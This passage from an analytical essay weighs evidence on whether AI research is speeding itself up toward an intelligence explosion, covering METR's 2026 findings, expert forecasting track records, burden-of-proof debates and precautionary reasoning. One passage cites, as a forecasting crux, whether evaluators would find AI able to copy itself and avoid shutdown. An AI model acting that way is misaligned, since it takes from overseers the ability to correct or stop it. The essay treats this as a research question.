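Cotra compares this to every researcher living through ten days for each day that passes in the rest of the world. Hiring ten times as many people would achieve much less.

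The calculation relies on many assumptions. It assumes that a point on AECI represents the same amount of underlying progress in 2026 as in 2024, that training compute kept growing at its old pace, which METR supports, and that AI caused most of the acceleration, which nostalgebraist doubts. The first step needs an estimate of software's past share of progress. The second needs a weight for labour, and it assumes the middle case for how well labour can replace experiments and that software progress rises in proportion to research effort. The third needs a guess about how quickly ideas get harder to find.

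The table shows how much the answer depends on two of these inputs, assuming that software supplied half of earlier progress and that AI caused all of the acceleration. It leaves out the third step. The last column uses the one-third weight on labour that Ho and Whitfill estimated from OpenAI's spending.

| Overall progress | Software progress | Labour needed if its weight is one-half | Labour needed if its weight is one-third |
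|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 times | 1.2 times | 1.4 times | 1.7 times |
| 1.4 times | 1.8 times | 3.2 times | 5.8 times |
| 1.9 times | 2.8 times | 7.8 times | 22 times |
| 2.9 times | 4.8 times | 23 times | about 110 times |

All four figures for overall progress come from METR's benchmark analysis, and the implied increase in labour ranges from 1.4 to about 110 times. Cotra acknowledges that her estimate is very uncertain. She notes that it matches the 12-fold gain Anthropic's staff reported, but this is weak confirmation because the poll was informal, people are bad at judging their own speed, and a wide range of answers would have looked like a match.

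*My picture of the present in AI* applies similar reasoning in the opposite direction. It starts from an estimate that AI makes engineers 1.6 times as fast and concludes that overall progress is only 1.15 to 1.2 times as fast. If software supplies 70% of progress, Cotra's first two steps would turn that 1.15 to 1.2 back into about 1.5 to 1.65. So the two calculations are based on largely the same assumptions about how research works, and their results are very different mostly because they start from different speed-ups.

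If METR is right about both the size and the cause of the acceleration, its finding counts against the strictest bottleneck models. With a σ of 0.5, research effort can at most double, which is not enough to make software progress 2.8 times as fast. The finding is compatible with milder bottlenecks, since at a σ of 0.83, ten times the labour would be about enough.

### Faster progress with growing inputs

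Together, these measurements make it likely that AI sped up AI research at Anthropic in 2026, although the size of the effect is still in doubt. The company was also hiring and buying chips throughout the period, so the measurements don't show that progress would keep accelerating without new staff and chips.

A loop that is too weak to sustain itself can still double the rate of progress. Suppose hiring and new chips alone would improve software by 10% a year, and every 1% improvement lets AI do enough extra research to produce another 0.5%. The first 10% then leads to another 5%, which leads to 2.5%, and so on, for a total of about 20%. This loop has a strength of 0.5, close to the 0.56 that Cunningham and colleagues calculated, and it would need a strength of 1 to sustain itself. If the hiring and chip purchases stopped, progress would gradually slow.

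A stronger loop in its early stages could also double the rate of progress, and one year of data isn't enough to distinguish the two. METR's main analysis compares the average rate before October 2025 with the average rate after it, so it doesn't show whether the rate was still rising at the end of the period.

Cotra's third step suggests watching whether Anthropic keeps up its doubled pace in 2027. If ideas are getting harder to find, and the company's staff and computing power grow no faster than before, it can keep up that pace only if AI's contribution continues to grow. A return to the old pace would suggest that AI had given research a one-time boost. But only progress that kept getting faster without more staff or chips would show that the loop sustains itself.

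## Expert opinion and the record of past forecasts

A year of company data can't show whether AI progress would keep accelerating by itself, so people often ask experts instead. But nobody has ever found out whether a forecast about an intelligence explosion was right, so experts can't use past results to judge how reliable their forecasts are. Asking experts works well in some fields where they can, such as weather forecasting. A forecaster who gives a 30% chance of rain finds out the next day whether it rained, and after a few thousand forecasts she has a good idea of how far to trust her judgement.

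### Expertise without feedback

*How We're Predicting AI* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) draws on psychological research to list the conditions under which experts judge well. Experts do best on repetitive tasks that they can break into parts and analyse objectively, and their performance drops sharply when they don't learn whether they were right. Predicting when human-level AI will arrive meets almost none of these conditions, and predicting how it would then change the pace of AI research meets even fewer.

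One study examined 95 predictions of when human-level AI would arrive, some from the 1950s. The predictions often differed by fifty years. More than a third put human-level AI 16 to 25 years away. One explanation is that such a date is soon enough to make a forecaster's work seem important, but too late to prove the forecaster wrong in mid-career.

Armstrong and Sotala's best-known conclusion, that experts' predictions looked just like everyone else's, came from a spreadsheet error. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, found that their data had no column showing who was an expert. The pair had misread a column showing how each person reached their prediction, so I. J. Good and Ray Kurzweil counted as experts in some rows and non-experts in others. Armstrong and Sotala accept the correction.

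When Armstrong sorted the forecasters again, the groups did differ. People working specifically on human-level AI put it 10 to 25 years away in 54% of their predictions, compared with 27% for other AI researchers and 13% for people who were neither researchers nor futurists. This doesn't show that the specialists knew more, since they may have gone into the field because they already expected human-level AI soon.

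The argument about feedback still holds after the correction, and it helps in choosing which questions to ask experts. An AI researcher often learns within weeks whether an idea worked and how long she had to wait for chips to test it, so her opinion on whether her team is short of computing power deserves a lot of weight. She has never seen what a million AI researchers would do with the same chips, so her opinion on that deserves less.

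People also need feedback on the specific comparison they are judging. The programmers in METR's 2025 trial could see how long their tasks took with AI, but not how long the same tasks would have taken without it, and they misjudged the difference. In *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, Armstrong, Sotala and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2014) found that experts were generally overconfident and that explicit models did better than expert judgement.

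### Inside and outside the AI companies

Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) invited 182 researchers to be interviewed for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. They interviewed the 25 who agreed, for 40 to 60 minutes each, in August and September 2025. Seven worked at leading AI companies, four used to work at one, nine were in universities, and five worked elsewhere in industry or at nonprofits. The interviewers asked whether and how AI would automate AI research, what companies would do with such systems, and what risks and remedies the researchers saw.

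Seventeen participants described much the same path, in which AI first helps with programming and then gradually takes over research. Only two clearly rejected the idea that AI could improve itself recursively. But 16 gave technical reasons to doubt explosive growth, and 20 named automated AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. These answers are compatible, since someone can doubt that an explosion will happen and still think the possibility is dangerous.

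Eleven participants mentioned computing power as a possible limit and five mentioned data. Fifteen distinguished between having research ideas and carrying them out, and often expected the ideas to be harder for AI. One PhD student argued that a few ideas matter far more than the rest, that experts with decades of experience struggle to recognise them, and that AI models tend to learn what is typical. A scientist at an AI company thought that once a model could evaluate its own answers, the shortage of human time would stop holding research back.

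Researchers at the companies mostly saw a clear path to automated research through gradual improvement, while academics more often expected major obstacles that would need new ideas. Armstrong and Sotala had drawn a similar distinction between "grind", a large amount of ordinary work, and "insight", a new idea. People can often predict how long grind will take, but not when someone will have an insight. The two groups therefore disagree about whether automating research is a problem of grind or insight, as well as about when it will happen.

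Participants offered several explanations for the split. One researcher with experience at a leading company said people there had watched earlier objections to AI progress turn out to be false. Academics described a culture that rewards scepticism, and one said colleagues might regard anyone who raised the subject as "a bit of a crackpot". Others pointed out that believers tend to join the companies, and that the companies have to impress investors. These explanations may all be true, but only the first is a reason to trust the company researchers more. Even they had only watched AI improve while staff and computing power grew, so they had not seen whether it would keep accelerating without that growth.

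Field and colleagues don't claim to have measured a consensus, and their sample also leans towards people who take the subject seriously. They found seven participants by searching for papers with terms such as "recursive self-improvement", and ten through recommendations and professional contacts. If researchers who considered automated research an urgent risk were three times as likely as others to accept the invitation, the 80% of participants who held this view would correspond to only 57% of those invited.

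Participants were told that an intelligence explosion meant *exponential* growth in capabilities. Most of the mathematical models predict faster growth than that, so a participant could have expected an explosion in this sense and still rejected the models' predictions.

Participants' answers about what would change their minds may be the most useful. Eight participants mentioned AI's programming ability, often citing METR's measure of task length. One said that if the trend held "you can put it on a calendar", with perhaps five more doublings needed to reach 40-hour tasks. At the 131-day doubling time that Tadepalli uses, five doublings would take about 22 months. Forecasters would then get some feedback, but only about when AI can do long research tasks.

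### Scoring the 2008 debate

Experts who write their predictions down can at least build up a track record. For *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a blogger searched about 700 pages of the debate for predictions that events over the following fifteen years could test. The test was whose view would have left a believer more surprised. Five predictions seemed fairly easy to judge:

| Question | Who did better |
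|---|---|
| Was Cyc, a database of facts coded by hand, a promising route to AI? | Yudkowsky, who said no |
| Would AI arrive before computer copies of human brains? | Yudkowsky, who said yes |
| Could AI systems easily share what they had learned? | Hanson, who said yes |
| Would improvements to one AI project help others? | Hanson, who said yes |
| Would algorithms matter much more than computing power? | Hanson, who doubted it |

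The blogger judged that Hanson did slightly better. The question about computing power counted most against Yudkowsky, who had guessed that a desktop computer from 2008, or even 1996, could probably run a mind about as intelligent as a person's.

Small decisions about scoring change the result. Two readers would have given the third question to Yudkowsky, because language models can't easily pass knowledge to one another and companies mostly train new models without reusing old ones. That would change the score from three to two for Hanson to three to two for Yudkowsky. The third and fourth questions cover nearly the same ground, and counting them as one would make the original score a tie at two each. One of the readers wanted to add two developments: the arrival of very general AI systems, which favours Yudkowsky, and the enormous investments by companies that sell AI to the world, which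 favour Hanson.

Yudkowsky thinks events went even further in his direction than he had argued ("reality was far to the Eliezer side of Eliezer"), because GPT-3 had a simpler design and could do a wider range of things than he had told Hanson to expect. The blogger searched the debate for this prediction and found similar claims, but no clear statement of it.

Yudkowsky also cited the self-taught Go program AlphaGo Zero as evidence that accumulated human knowledge matters little. Hanson considered it very weak evidence, since he had always accepted that narrow programs could progress quickly this way. Language models are evidence against Yudkowsky's view, because companies train them on a large share of everything people have written.

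Counting only what people wrote down protects well against hindsight, but it limits the score to subjects that Hanson and Yudkowsky happened to argue about and that events had already tested. None of the five questions was about whether AI that improves AI would keep accelerating. The third and fourth were about whether one project could keep its gains to itself, so Hanson's wins there are some evidence against a single project suddenly getting far ahead of the others. The blogger also took the result as support for Hanson's rule of relying on tested abstractions, but a one-point lead seems like weak evidence for that.

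### Forecasts that were too slow

More recent forecasts are easier to score because the forecasters gave numbers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* (2025) covers a tournament the institute held in 2022. The 169 participants included experts in subjects such as AI and climate change, and superforecasters, who have excellent records on ordinary questions about world events. By 2025, 38 of the 172 questions had known answers. The table shows the probabilities participants gave to the AI outcomes that occurred.

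| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (mathematics problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Both groups underestimated progress, the superforecasters more than the experts. Rapid progress in language models largely explains all four results, so the questions aren't independent. If they were, the results would favour the experts by about 65 to one. The largest ratio on any single question, nearly four to one, is a fairer measure of how much we learned about the two groups.

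The two groups were about equally accurate across all 38 questions, but superforecasters were more accurate on green technology, where both groups overestimated progress. Individual forecasters in both groups were no more accurate than a simple formula that extended the existing trend.

Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, found much the same over the 18 months to October 2026. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, and AI experts underestimated it less. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and what they predicted for the next six months usually took between six and eighteen. Todd, a writer on AI, expected more progress than most forecasters did, but he still predicted a score of only 32% on the FrontierMath benchmark by the end of 2026. AI reached 94% by September.

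The largest forecasting errors were in mathematics. In December 2024, over a thousand AI researchers answered a survey about when AI would solve an open problem on the level of the Millennium Prize Problems, seven famous questions in mathematics. Their median answer was about 2054. The median expert in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Karger, Murphy and colleagues, 2025) gave a 60% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem, or substantially help to, by 2040. Todd reports that AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, although formal validation could take several years.

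The same panel also underestimated progress in programming. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports a survey from late 2025 in which the median expert expected the best score on a set of very hard programming problems to reach 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached that score soon after the survey closed.

A reader pointed out, though, that the set contained only 15 problems. GPT-5.2 solved five, while the previous best models had solved three between them. On a test this small, solving a few more problems can amount to five years of expected progress.

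In spring 2026 the panel predicted how long a task AI would be able to complete with 80% reliability by the end of the year. The median expert forecast was 3.4 hours, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. Anthropic's Mythos reached 3.1 hours before the survey closed. Over the previous nine months, experts' average forecast of AI's impact by 2040 had risen only from 7.86 to 8.06 on a scale where electricity is an 8 and the rise of humans is a 10.

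Some forecasters did well, and a few expected too much. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that the median forecast for the FrontierMath benchmark was 40% and the result was 40.7%, although forecasters underestimated progress on Cybench, another benchmark, by 20 percentage points. The AI 2027 scenario, which describes a takeoff in 2027, predicted faster progress than occurred on most measures. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), who helped write the scenario, estimated in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that actual progress was about 65% of the predicted pace, a figure later revised to about 75%. But the scenario underestimated revenue, predicting that the largest AI company would be earning $38 billion a year by September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion.

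As with the 2008 debate, the verdict on forecasters depends on which questions are scored. Todd notes that he and most other forecasters correctly expected no large effect on employment or GDP by this point. Someone who scored only economic forecasts might conclude that forecasters had understood AI quite well.

One reason Todd gives for his errors is that he often guessed halfway between the old trend in AI progress and a faster one that began in 2024. In early 2025 he couldn't tell whether the new pace would last, and it did. This counts against assuming that progress will return to its old rate, but the speedup came with reasoning models, so it is poor evidence for a self-improvement loop.

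### Revisions in November 2026

The AI Futures Project, which published AI 2027, sharply shortened its forecasts in its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* of November 2026. All the forecasters now thought that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027, unless people deliberately slowed development. Previously, the forecaster who expected it soonest had given it only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. The forecasters also gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI would beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

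The forecasters' main evidence was an estimate that AI was already speeding up research at one company. Their revision came five days after METR published its finding that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled. *My picture of the present in AI* had put AI's effect on overall progress at only 1.15 to 1.2 times, so a doubling was a good reason for them to change their minds. But a reader who has already taken METR's finding into account should not count it twice by treating the revision as separate evidence.

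The revision also doesn't include the project's track record. Lifland and Kokotajlo's earlier scenario predicted faster progress than occurred on most measures, while most other forecasters predicted slower progress than occurred. A reader could use the first fact to argue for later dates and the second to defend the new ones.

### A debate that changed few minds

If forecasters disagree because they haven't properly heard one another's arguments, a long discussion should bring them closer. The Forecasting Research Institute tried this in April and May 2023 with 22 people who disagreed about the danger from AI. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* (2024) reports that the concerned group, made up of AI experts, gave a median 20% chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe, such as human extinction, by 2100. The sceptics, mostly superforecasters, gave 0.12%. Neither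 group moved far towards the other.

The institute found little sign that participants had failed to engage or misunderstood one another. Different expectations about the next few years didn't explain much of the gap between their views either. Participants looked for questions that would be answered before 2030 and would change their minds. One of the best was whether independent evaluators would discover that AI could copy itself and avoid being shut down, and they expected the answer to close only about 5% of the gap.

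The two groups agreed much more about the distant future. Sceptics gave a 30% chance, and the concerned group 40%, that AI would cause severe harm within the next thousand years, including outcomes less extreme than extinction. 80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* (2024) also highlights this finding. Much of the dispute was therefore about how fast things would happen, which is close to the dispute about takeoff speed.

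Some participants traced their disagreement to different starting points. Sceptics tended to start from how slowly the world usually changes, while the concerned group started from what has often happened to other species when a more intelligent one arrived. These are competing reference classes, as in Hanson and Yudkowsky's debate. A few more years of benchmark results give neither side much reason to switch.

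The collaboration was about catastrophe, and an intelligence explosion might happen without one. Still, its result gives reason to doubt that more discussion will settle the matter. Participants had time and help, and were asked to find tests together, but the best tests they found would barely have changed their views.

### What an accurate forecaster knows

In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, participants' accuracy on the questions whose answers are now known had almost no correlation with how much long-term risk they saw. Identifying the people who best predicted recent AI progress therefore may not help settle how much long-term risk to expect.

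A forecaster can also be right for reasons that have little to do with self-improvement. Suppose Ada expects rapid progress because companies keep hiring and buying chips, while Ben expects it because AI is taking over AI research and self-improvement is close to sustaining itself. Both predict that a benchmark score will double within a year, and it does. Both have shown they understand the near future of AI better than someone who predicted stagnation, but we can't tell from the result which is right about the cause.

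Even if Ben's theory made rapid progress somewhat more likely, observing that progress would be weak evidence for the theory. Suppose a year of rapid progress has a 70% chance if the loop is close to sustaining itself and a 50% chance if it isn't. After one such year, someone who started with a 20% probability that the loop is close should raise it to about 26%. Further years of rapid progress would add less than this calculation suggests, because continued hiring and chip purchases could explain all of them.

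Simple trend formulas matched or beat most human forecasters in the tournament because most of the trends continued. But a formula that extends a trend contains no information about what drives the trend, so it can't predict what would happen if computing power stopped growing or AI took over most of the research. Von Foerster's population curve was accurate for decades while the trend continued, then failed when the cause of population growth changed.

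AI may soon produce most forecasts. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, writes that AI forecasters already equal or beat the best people on ordinary questions, and that researchers now need to learn how far this success carries over to other kinds. One kind is the conditional question, about what would follow if something else happened. Good's original claim about an ultraintelligent machine has that form. AI forecasters can practise on thousands of elections and wars, but like people, they have no past intelligence explosions to learn from.

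Forecasters could build a more relevant record by choosing questions to which the theories imply different answers. For instance, they could predict how much a company's software efficiency will improve in a year when its staff and computing power hardly grow. Ada would expect progress to slow and Ben would expect it to continue, so both would learn something from the result that they couldn't learn from another benchmark score.

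## Burden and standards of proof

People have to form opinions about an intelligence explosion and decide what to do before better evidence is available. They disagree about which side bears the burden of proof, which is the obligation to support a claim or else let the other side's view stand by default. The standard of proof is how strong that support must be before people believe the claim or act on it.

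### Does an untestable claim deserve a hearing?

In October 2013 the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström, whose readers complained that he took futurist ideas too seriously, invited his colleague David Sumpter to argue the other side on his blog. In *Why "intelligence explosion" and many other futurist arguments are nonsense*, Sumpter (2013) called the arguments he had read nonsense because they had no connection to anything people had observed, though he found nothing illogical in them.

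Sumpter imagines a woman in Mesopotamia 5,000 years ago who sees a chariot for the first time and predicts vehicles without horses, tracks across the whole planet, and flying machines whose bombs can destroy cities. Her predictions all come true, but Sumpter thinks her neighbours are right to call them nonsense, because a passing chariot is no evidence about bombers. He thinks they would do better to ask whether a chariot could have four wheels, and then build a wagon for the harvest. Similarly, he thought researchers in 2013 should ask whether a person-sized robot could stay upright for two minutes in a gust of wind.

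Häggström (2013), in *No nonsense*, replied the next day. He took Sumpter to be claiming both that the subject is unscientific and that an explosion is very unlikely, and pointed out that if the first claim is true, the second is unscientific too. Sumpter answered that he had never called an explosion unlikely and didn't know whether one would happen. This is consistent, but his argument then can't reassure anyone, because if the evidence is too thin to forecast an explosion, it is also too thin to forecast that there won't be one.

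Häggström also denied that a forecast must be directly testable to be scientific. Nobody can yet check a forecast of the climate in 2100, but scientists derive such forecasts from things they can check, such as the greenhouse effect. He admitted that climate science is far better established. Sumpter replied that climate scientists have much more data, not just more time to think.

We also can't tell from a task's difficulty how likely people are to complete it. Häggström had finished the Gothenburg half marathon in all 16 of his attempts, so he gave himself a 97% chance of finishing the next one and a 99.5% chance of completing its first 500 metres, although the full race is 42 times as long. Sumpter's use of Bayes' theorem has a related problem. We can use the theorem to divide our confidence among rival hypotheses, but the waggon and the bomber aren't rivals, and people eventually built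 both.

Sumpter made his better argument in the comments. He said he could construct many plausible models of future AI, some with an intelligence explosion and some without, and had no data to choose between them. He told Häggström that "the onus is on you to provide the data". Häggström accepted this but asked what the data were needed for. He had none demonstrating that an explosion was likely, but he thought there were plenty that could inform a theory, including Moore's law and the fact that nature had produced intelligence at least once. Sumpter wanted data that could inform a theory, and thought the theorists had gone far beyond what those data supported. He suggested comparing how much space their work and *On the Origin of Species* give to evidence.

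That was a fair criticism in 2013. By 2026 researchers had models with measurable terms, rough estimates of those terms, and data from inside AI companies, so part of the subject had begun to meet Sumpter's definition of science, in which people make predictions, test them and revise their models. His description of computer science as "in crisis at its lack of progress" held up less well, because deep learning transformed the field shortly afterwards.

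### Extraordinary claims

Thorstad is willing to consider the hypothesis but sets a high standard of proof. He says that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence, so proponents must give many excellent reasons to expect very fast growth, rather than just show that it is physically possible or offer "a few suggestive considerations". Until they do, he thinks we should give the hypothesis a low probability. He concludes that neither Chalmers nor Bostrom has given such reasons.

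He calls a claim extraordinary if it has a low prior probability. The principle then follows from Bayes' theorem. A prior of 1% is the same as odds of 1 to 99, so the evidence must be 99 times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false to bring the claim to even odds. With a prior of 10%, it only has to be 9 times as likely. The last column of the table shows how probable each reader would consider the claim after seeing the same fairly strong evidence.

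| Prior | Evidence needed for even odds | Probability after evidence that is 20 times as likely if the claim is true |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 999 to 1 | 2% |
| 1% | 99 to 1 | 17% |
| 10% | 9 to 1 | 69% |
| 30% | 2.3 to 1 | 90% |

Two people can therefore agree completely about what the evidence is worth and still disagree about whether to believe the claim.

Extraordinary evidence doesn't have to look impressive. The chance that a lottery will draw a particular six numbers may be one in 14 million, yet most of us rightly believe the result when we read it in a newspaper, because a newspaper would hardly ever print those numbers if the lottery had drawn others. No single observation about AI favors one hypothesis over another anywhere near as strongly. Several weaker observations could together, since two independent pieces of evidence that each favor a hypothesis by 10 to 1 favor it by 100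 to 1 combined. But many of the arguments for an explosion share an assumption, such as that more AI researchers would produce proportionately more research. If that assumption is false, all the arguments that rely on it fail, so we can't simply multiply their strengths.

### Where the priors come from

Thorstad's principle is sound, but it doesn't determine whether the prior should be 1% or 10%. He favors a low prior because the growth would be so unusual. The growth he calls "extraordinary" is exponential or hyperbolic and lasts until machines are as far beyond us as we are beyond mice.

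Thorstad's version of the claim is extraordinary because it requires growth that is both fast and sustained. Exponential growth alone is not rare; chip density, for example, grew exponentially for more than forty years. It can also be slow. Thorstad calculates that intelligence growing at 2% a year would take almost 350 years to rise a thousandfold, which is too slow to count as an explosion. Someone could sensibly give a 1% prior to a thousandfold rise in general intelligence within two years and a 30% prior to AI research speeding up by itself for a while. It helps to establish which of these claims is meant before arguing about who has the burden of proof.

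Sceptics can also point to earlier forecasts. According to *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025), the historian Henry Adams noticed in 1904 that coal production kept doubling, and proposed a general law of acceleration. He later extended it to human thought and expected progress to resemble "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest. Von Foerster's forecast of an infinite population was for 2026. People who notice an acceleration evidently tend to expect too much of it, which is a good reason to lower the prior for any forecast based mainly on extrapolating a curve.

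Thorstad argues both that the singularity hypothesis is extraordinary and that good ideas become harder to find. A reader who accepts both arguments risks counting the same reason twice. If she gives the hypothesis a 1% prior because research usually gets harder, she has already used that fact, so she can't treat it as new evidence and lower the probability to 0.1%.

One argument for a higher prior is that AI might restore a feedback loop like the one Kremer described between population and invention. Another is that published estimates of r, the returns to research, lie on both sides of 1, though most fall below 1 after the discount for fixed computing power. Someone who gives self-sustaining acceleration only a 1% chance needs to explain why nearly all of those estimates are too high, not just uncertain.

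Fisher and Severini think such disagreements have more to do with people's views of history than with technical knowledge. They cite the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, who attributed the difference between AI optimists and pessimists to temperament and described himself as "mildly depressed". They also argue that people who think AI will inevitably transform society, rather than just probably, have a formidable burden of proof. That seems right, and anyone who calls an explosion impossible has the same burden for the same reason.

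The idea of a burden of proof comes from courts, which have to reach a verdict even when the evidence is poor. A jury may acquit someone it thinks is probably guilty. Opinions don't need a default verdict, because we can simply consider a claim 15% likely. *Criticisms of intelligence explosion* (lukeprog, 2011) collected objections on LessWrong, and a commenter observed that many of them only undermine an argument *for* an explosion. If such an objection succeeds, we should return to our prior probability of an explosion, since lowering it to zero would require evidence against the explosion itself.

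### Sixty years without an explosion

One sceptic, Mohamed El Louadi of the University of Tunis, has tried to supply such evidence. In late November 2025 he wrote in *Humanity in the Age of AI* that the record since Good's paper contained "exactly zero instances" of what Good described, and that this demanded a Bayesian update towards scepticism about a catastrophe in the near future.

Good's 1965 claim was conditional on an ultraintelligent machine, so the sixty years since barely test it, but they are some evidence about dates. Laplace's rule of succession, a simple formula, gives an event that hasn't occurred in 60 years about a 14% chance of occurring in the next 10, a probability few people would ignore. This isn't a serious forecast, since the formula treats every year as an equally good opportunity, although far more people were working on AI in 2025 than in 1965.

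El Louadi also argued that progress showed no sign of feeding on itself. His evidence was weak even in 2025. One of his graphs shows AI improving with no sudden acceleration, but he calculated the line from the growth in computing power and a standard formula instead of plotting measured results, so it couldn't have shown an acceleration with any cause other than growth in computing power. He also noted that yearly gains on MMLU, a test of exam questions, fell from 16.1 points in 2021 to 3.6 in 2025 while spending on research rose almost fivefold. But scores can't exceed 100%, so gains on any such test shrink as models approach that limit.

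Evidence from 2026 counters part of his case. If METR is right that Anthropic's progress roughly doubled and that AI was the main reason, AI was contributing to its own improvement within a year of his paper. His main observation still held, however, because nobody had yet seen an AI keep improving itself autonomously.

The doubling should also move a sceptic less than the headlines might suggest, since a loop too weak to sustain itself could have produced it. Suppose a loop that was becoming self-sustaining was twice as likely to produce the doubling as one that wasn't. A reader who thought there was a 1% chance that the loop was becoming self-sustaining should then raise that to about 2%, and one who thought there was a 10% chance should raise it to about 18%. Cotra writes that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year. Thorstad's demand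 for strong evidence applies fully to the assumption that it compounds, because one doubling doesn't show that another will follow.

### The chance that the argument is wrong

People on both sides sometimes give probabilities very close to 0% or 100%. *Probing the Improbable* (Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg, 2010) explains why such probabilities are hard to justify. It examines safety reports on the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator that some people feared might destroy the Earth. When a physicist calculates that the chance of disaster is one in a billion, that is the chance *if the calculation is sound*. The theory behind it might be false, the model might leave something out, or someone might have made an arithmetic mistake.

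The full probability therefore has two parts:

probability of the event = (chance the argument is sound × probability if it is sound) + (chance the argument is flawed × probability if it is flawed)

In 1954, weapons designers expected the American hydrogen bomb test Castle Bravo to release the energy of about 6 million tons of TNT. It released 15 million. They had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium in the bomb would hardly react, and more care with the rest of the calculation would not have corrected that mistake.

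Suppose two people have opposite arguments about an intelligence explosion. The believer's argument, if sound, makes an explosion 99.9% likely, and the denier's, if sound, makes it 0.1% likely. Each admits a 20% chance that their own argument is flawed, in which case they would put the probability at 10%.

- The believer should say 0.8 × 99.9% + 0.2 × 10%, or about 82%.
- The denier should say 0.8 × 0.1% + 0.2 × 10%, or about 2.1%.

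Making either argument look even more conclusive would barely change these figures, because the believer can't get above 82%, or the denier below 2%, without reducing the chance of a flaw. A 20% chance of a flaw is hardly a harsh estimate in this debate, since Good's claim of certainty and Chollet's claim of impossibility both failed.

This reasoning doesn't make every wild idea plausible. If the denier's fallback were 0.01% instead of 10%, admitting that the argument might be flawed would leave the answer at about 0.1%. So the prior matters again, as the probability someone would give if their favourite argument turned out to be worthless. Having several arguments also helps. Three independent ones, each with a 20% chance of a flaw, would all be flawed less than 1% of the time, although arguments about AI are seldom independent.

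### Acting on a small probability

A reader of the exchange between Sumpter and Häggström thought they really disagreed about when to theorise, not about evidence. Scientists distrust grand theories because in most fields they lose nothing by waiting for the details. The reader argued that theorising early was worthwhile here because people might not get a second chance after the first machine surpasses them. This is an argument about what to do, and someone could accept it while thinking an intelligence explosion improbable.

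Suppose a precaution costs 1 and would avert a loss of 50 if an intelligence explosion happened. On average, it is worth taking whenever the probability of an explosion is above 1 in 50, or 2%. A person who puts the probability at 5% doesn't believe there will be an explosion, but should still take the precaution, because it costs 1 and avoids an expected loss of 2.5. If the precaution would work only half the time, the break-even probability rises to 4%.

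The break-even probability also depends on the action. Suppose the loss is still 50 and either of two actions would avert it. A reporting rule that does 0.1 in harm is justified if the probability is above 0.2%, while a long pause in AI development that does 10 in harm is justified only above 20%, so no single standard of proof can suit both. Someone who says that the evidence "isn't strong enough to act on" should say which action they mean.

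One of several strong objections to this kind of calculation is that people invent the numbers. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024) that forecasters have no suitable past cases to count and no established theory to calculate from, so they are giving their feelings a false precision. The estimates from the two groups in the 2023 adversarial collaboration lead to very different results. If a precaution were certain to avert a loss of 50, the concerned group's 20% would justify accepting a loss of up to 10 to take it, and the sceptics' 0.12% would justify only 0.06.

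A government that does nothing is acting as if the probability were below the break-even point, even if it refuses to estimate that probability. The calculation is most useful when it gives the same answer across the range of estimates that informed people find reasonable. When it doesn't, it at least shows which number they disagree about.

Precautions can also do harm. Suppose a government allows only a few licensed companies to build advanced AI, and this adds one percentage point to the chance that someone will abuse the concentrated power, causing another loss of 50. That adds 0.5 to the expected loss from the precaution and raises the break-even point from 2% to 3%. Warnings may do harm too. Fisher and Severini point out that believing in a coming transformation gives companies and countries a reason to race to reach it first.

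Finally, a large enough loss seems to justify any precaution. If the loss is 50 billion instead of 50, the precaution is worth taking at a probability of one in 50 billion, so almost any frightening story is enough to justify it. A commenter on lukeprog's post compared the case for making AI safety an overriding priority to "Pascal's mugging", a thought experiment in which a stranger demands your money and promises an astronomical reward. The same reasoning can always support the opposite action if we start from a different story. Good, for example, thought that humanity's survival depended on building an ultraintelligent machine early, which would make delay the dangerous choice.

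This objection works well against arguments from tiny probabilities, but it is much weaker at 5%, a level of risk people routinely insure against. Opposite risks also don't cancel just because both exist. We would have to compare the chance that delay prevents a disaster with the chance that it causes one, and there is no reason to expect the two to be equal.

Narayanan and Kapoor prefer not to rely on the probability. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argue that AI will probably spread through society over decades, as electricity did, but they recommend policies that would help, or at least do little harm, whether or not this is true, such as AI incident reporting, whistleblower protection and stronger defences against cyberattacks. They oppose trying to keep powerful AI in a few hands because they think this would concentrate power and leave society more fragile if AI turned out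 to be a normal technology.

This is a good way to choose what to do first, and it gives people who disagree about an intelligence explosion something to agree on. Ord's proposal that companies report how long each generation of AI takes to build would easily qualify. But the approach can't settle every choice. A mandatory halt would do a lot of harm if progress will be slow, and might be the only adequate response if progress will soon be extremely fast. Ruling it out because it fails on one view gives that view more weight. Governments that start with the policies everyone can accept will still have to decide how much evidence would justify the others.

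### A threshold written into company policy

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets out in advance which levels of AI capability call for stronger safeguards, including one for automated AI research. An earlier version required the company to judge whether each new model had reached one of these levels. In February, Anthropic (2026) acknowledged that it was becoming increasingly difficult to rule out with confidence that a model had done so, and that ruling it out required assessments "more subjective than we would like"; it rewrote the policy two weeks later.

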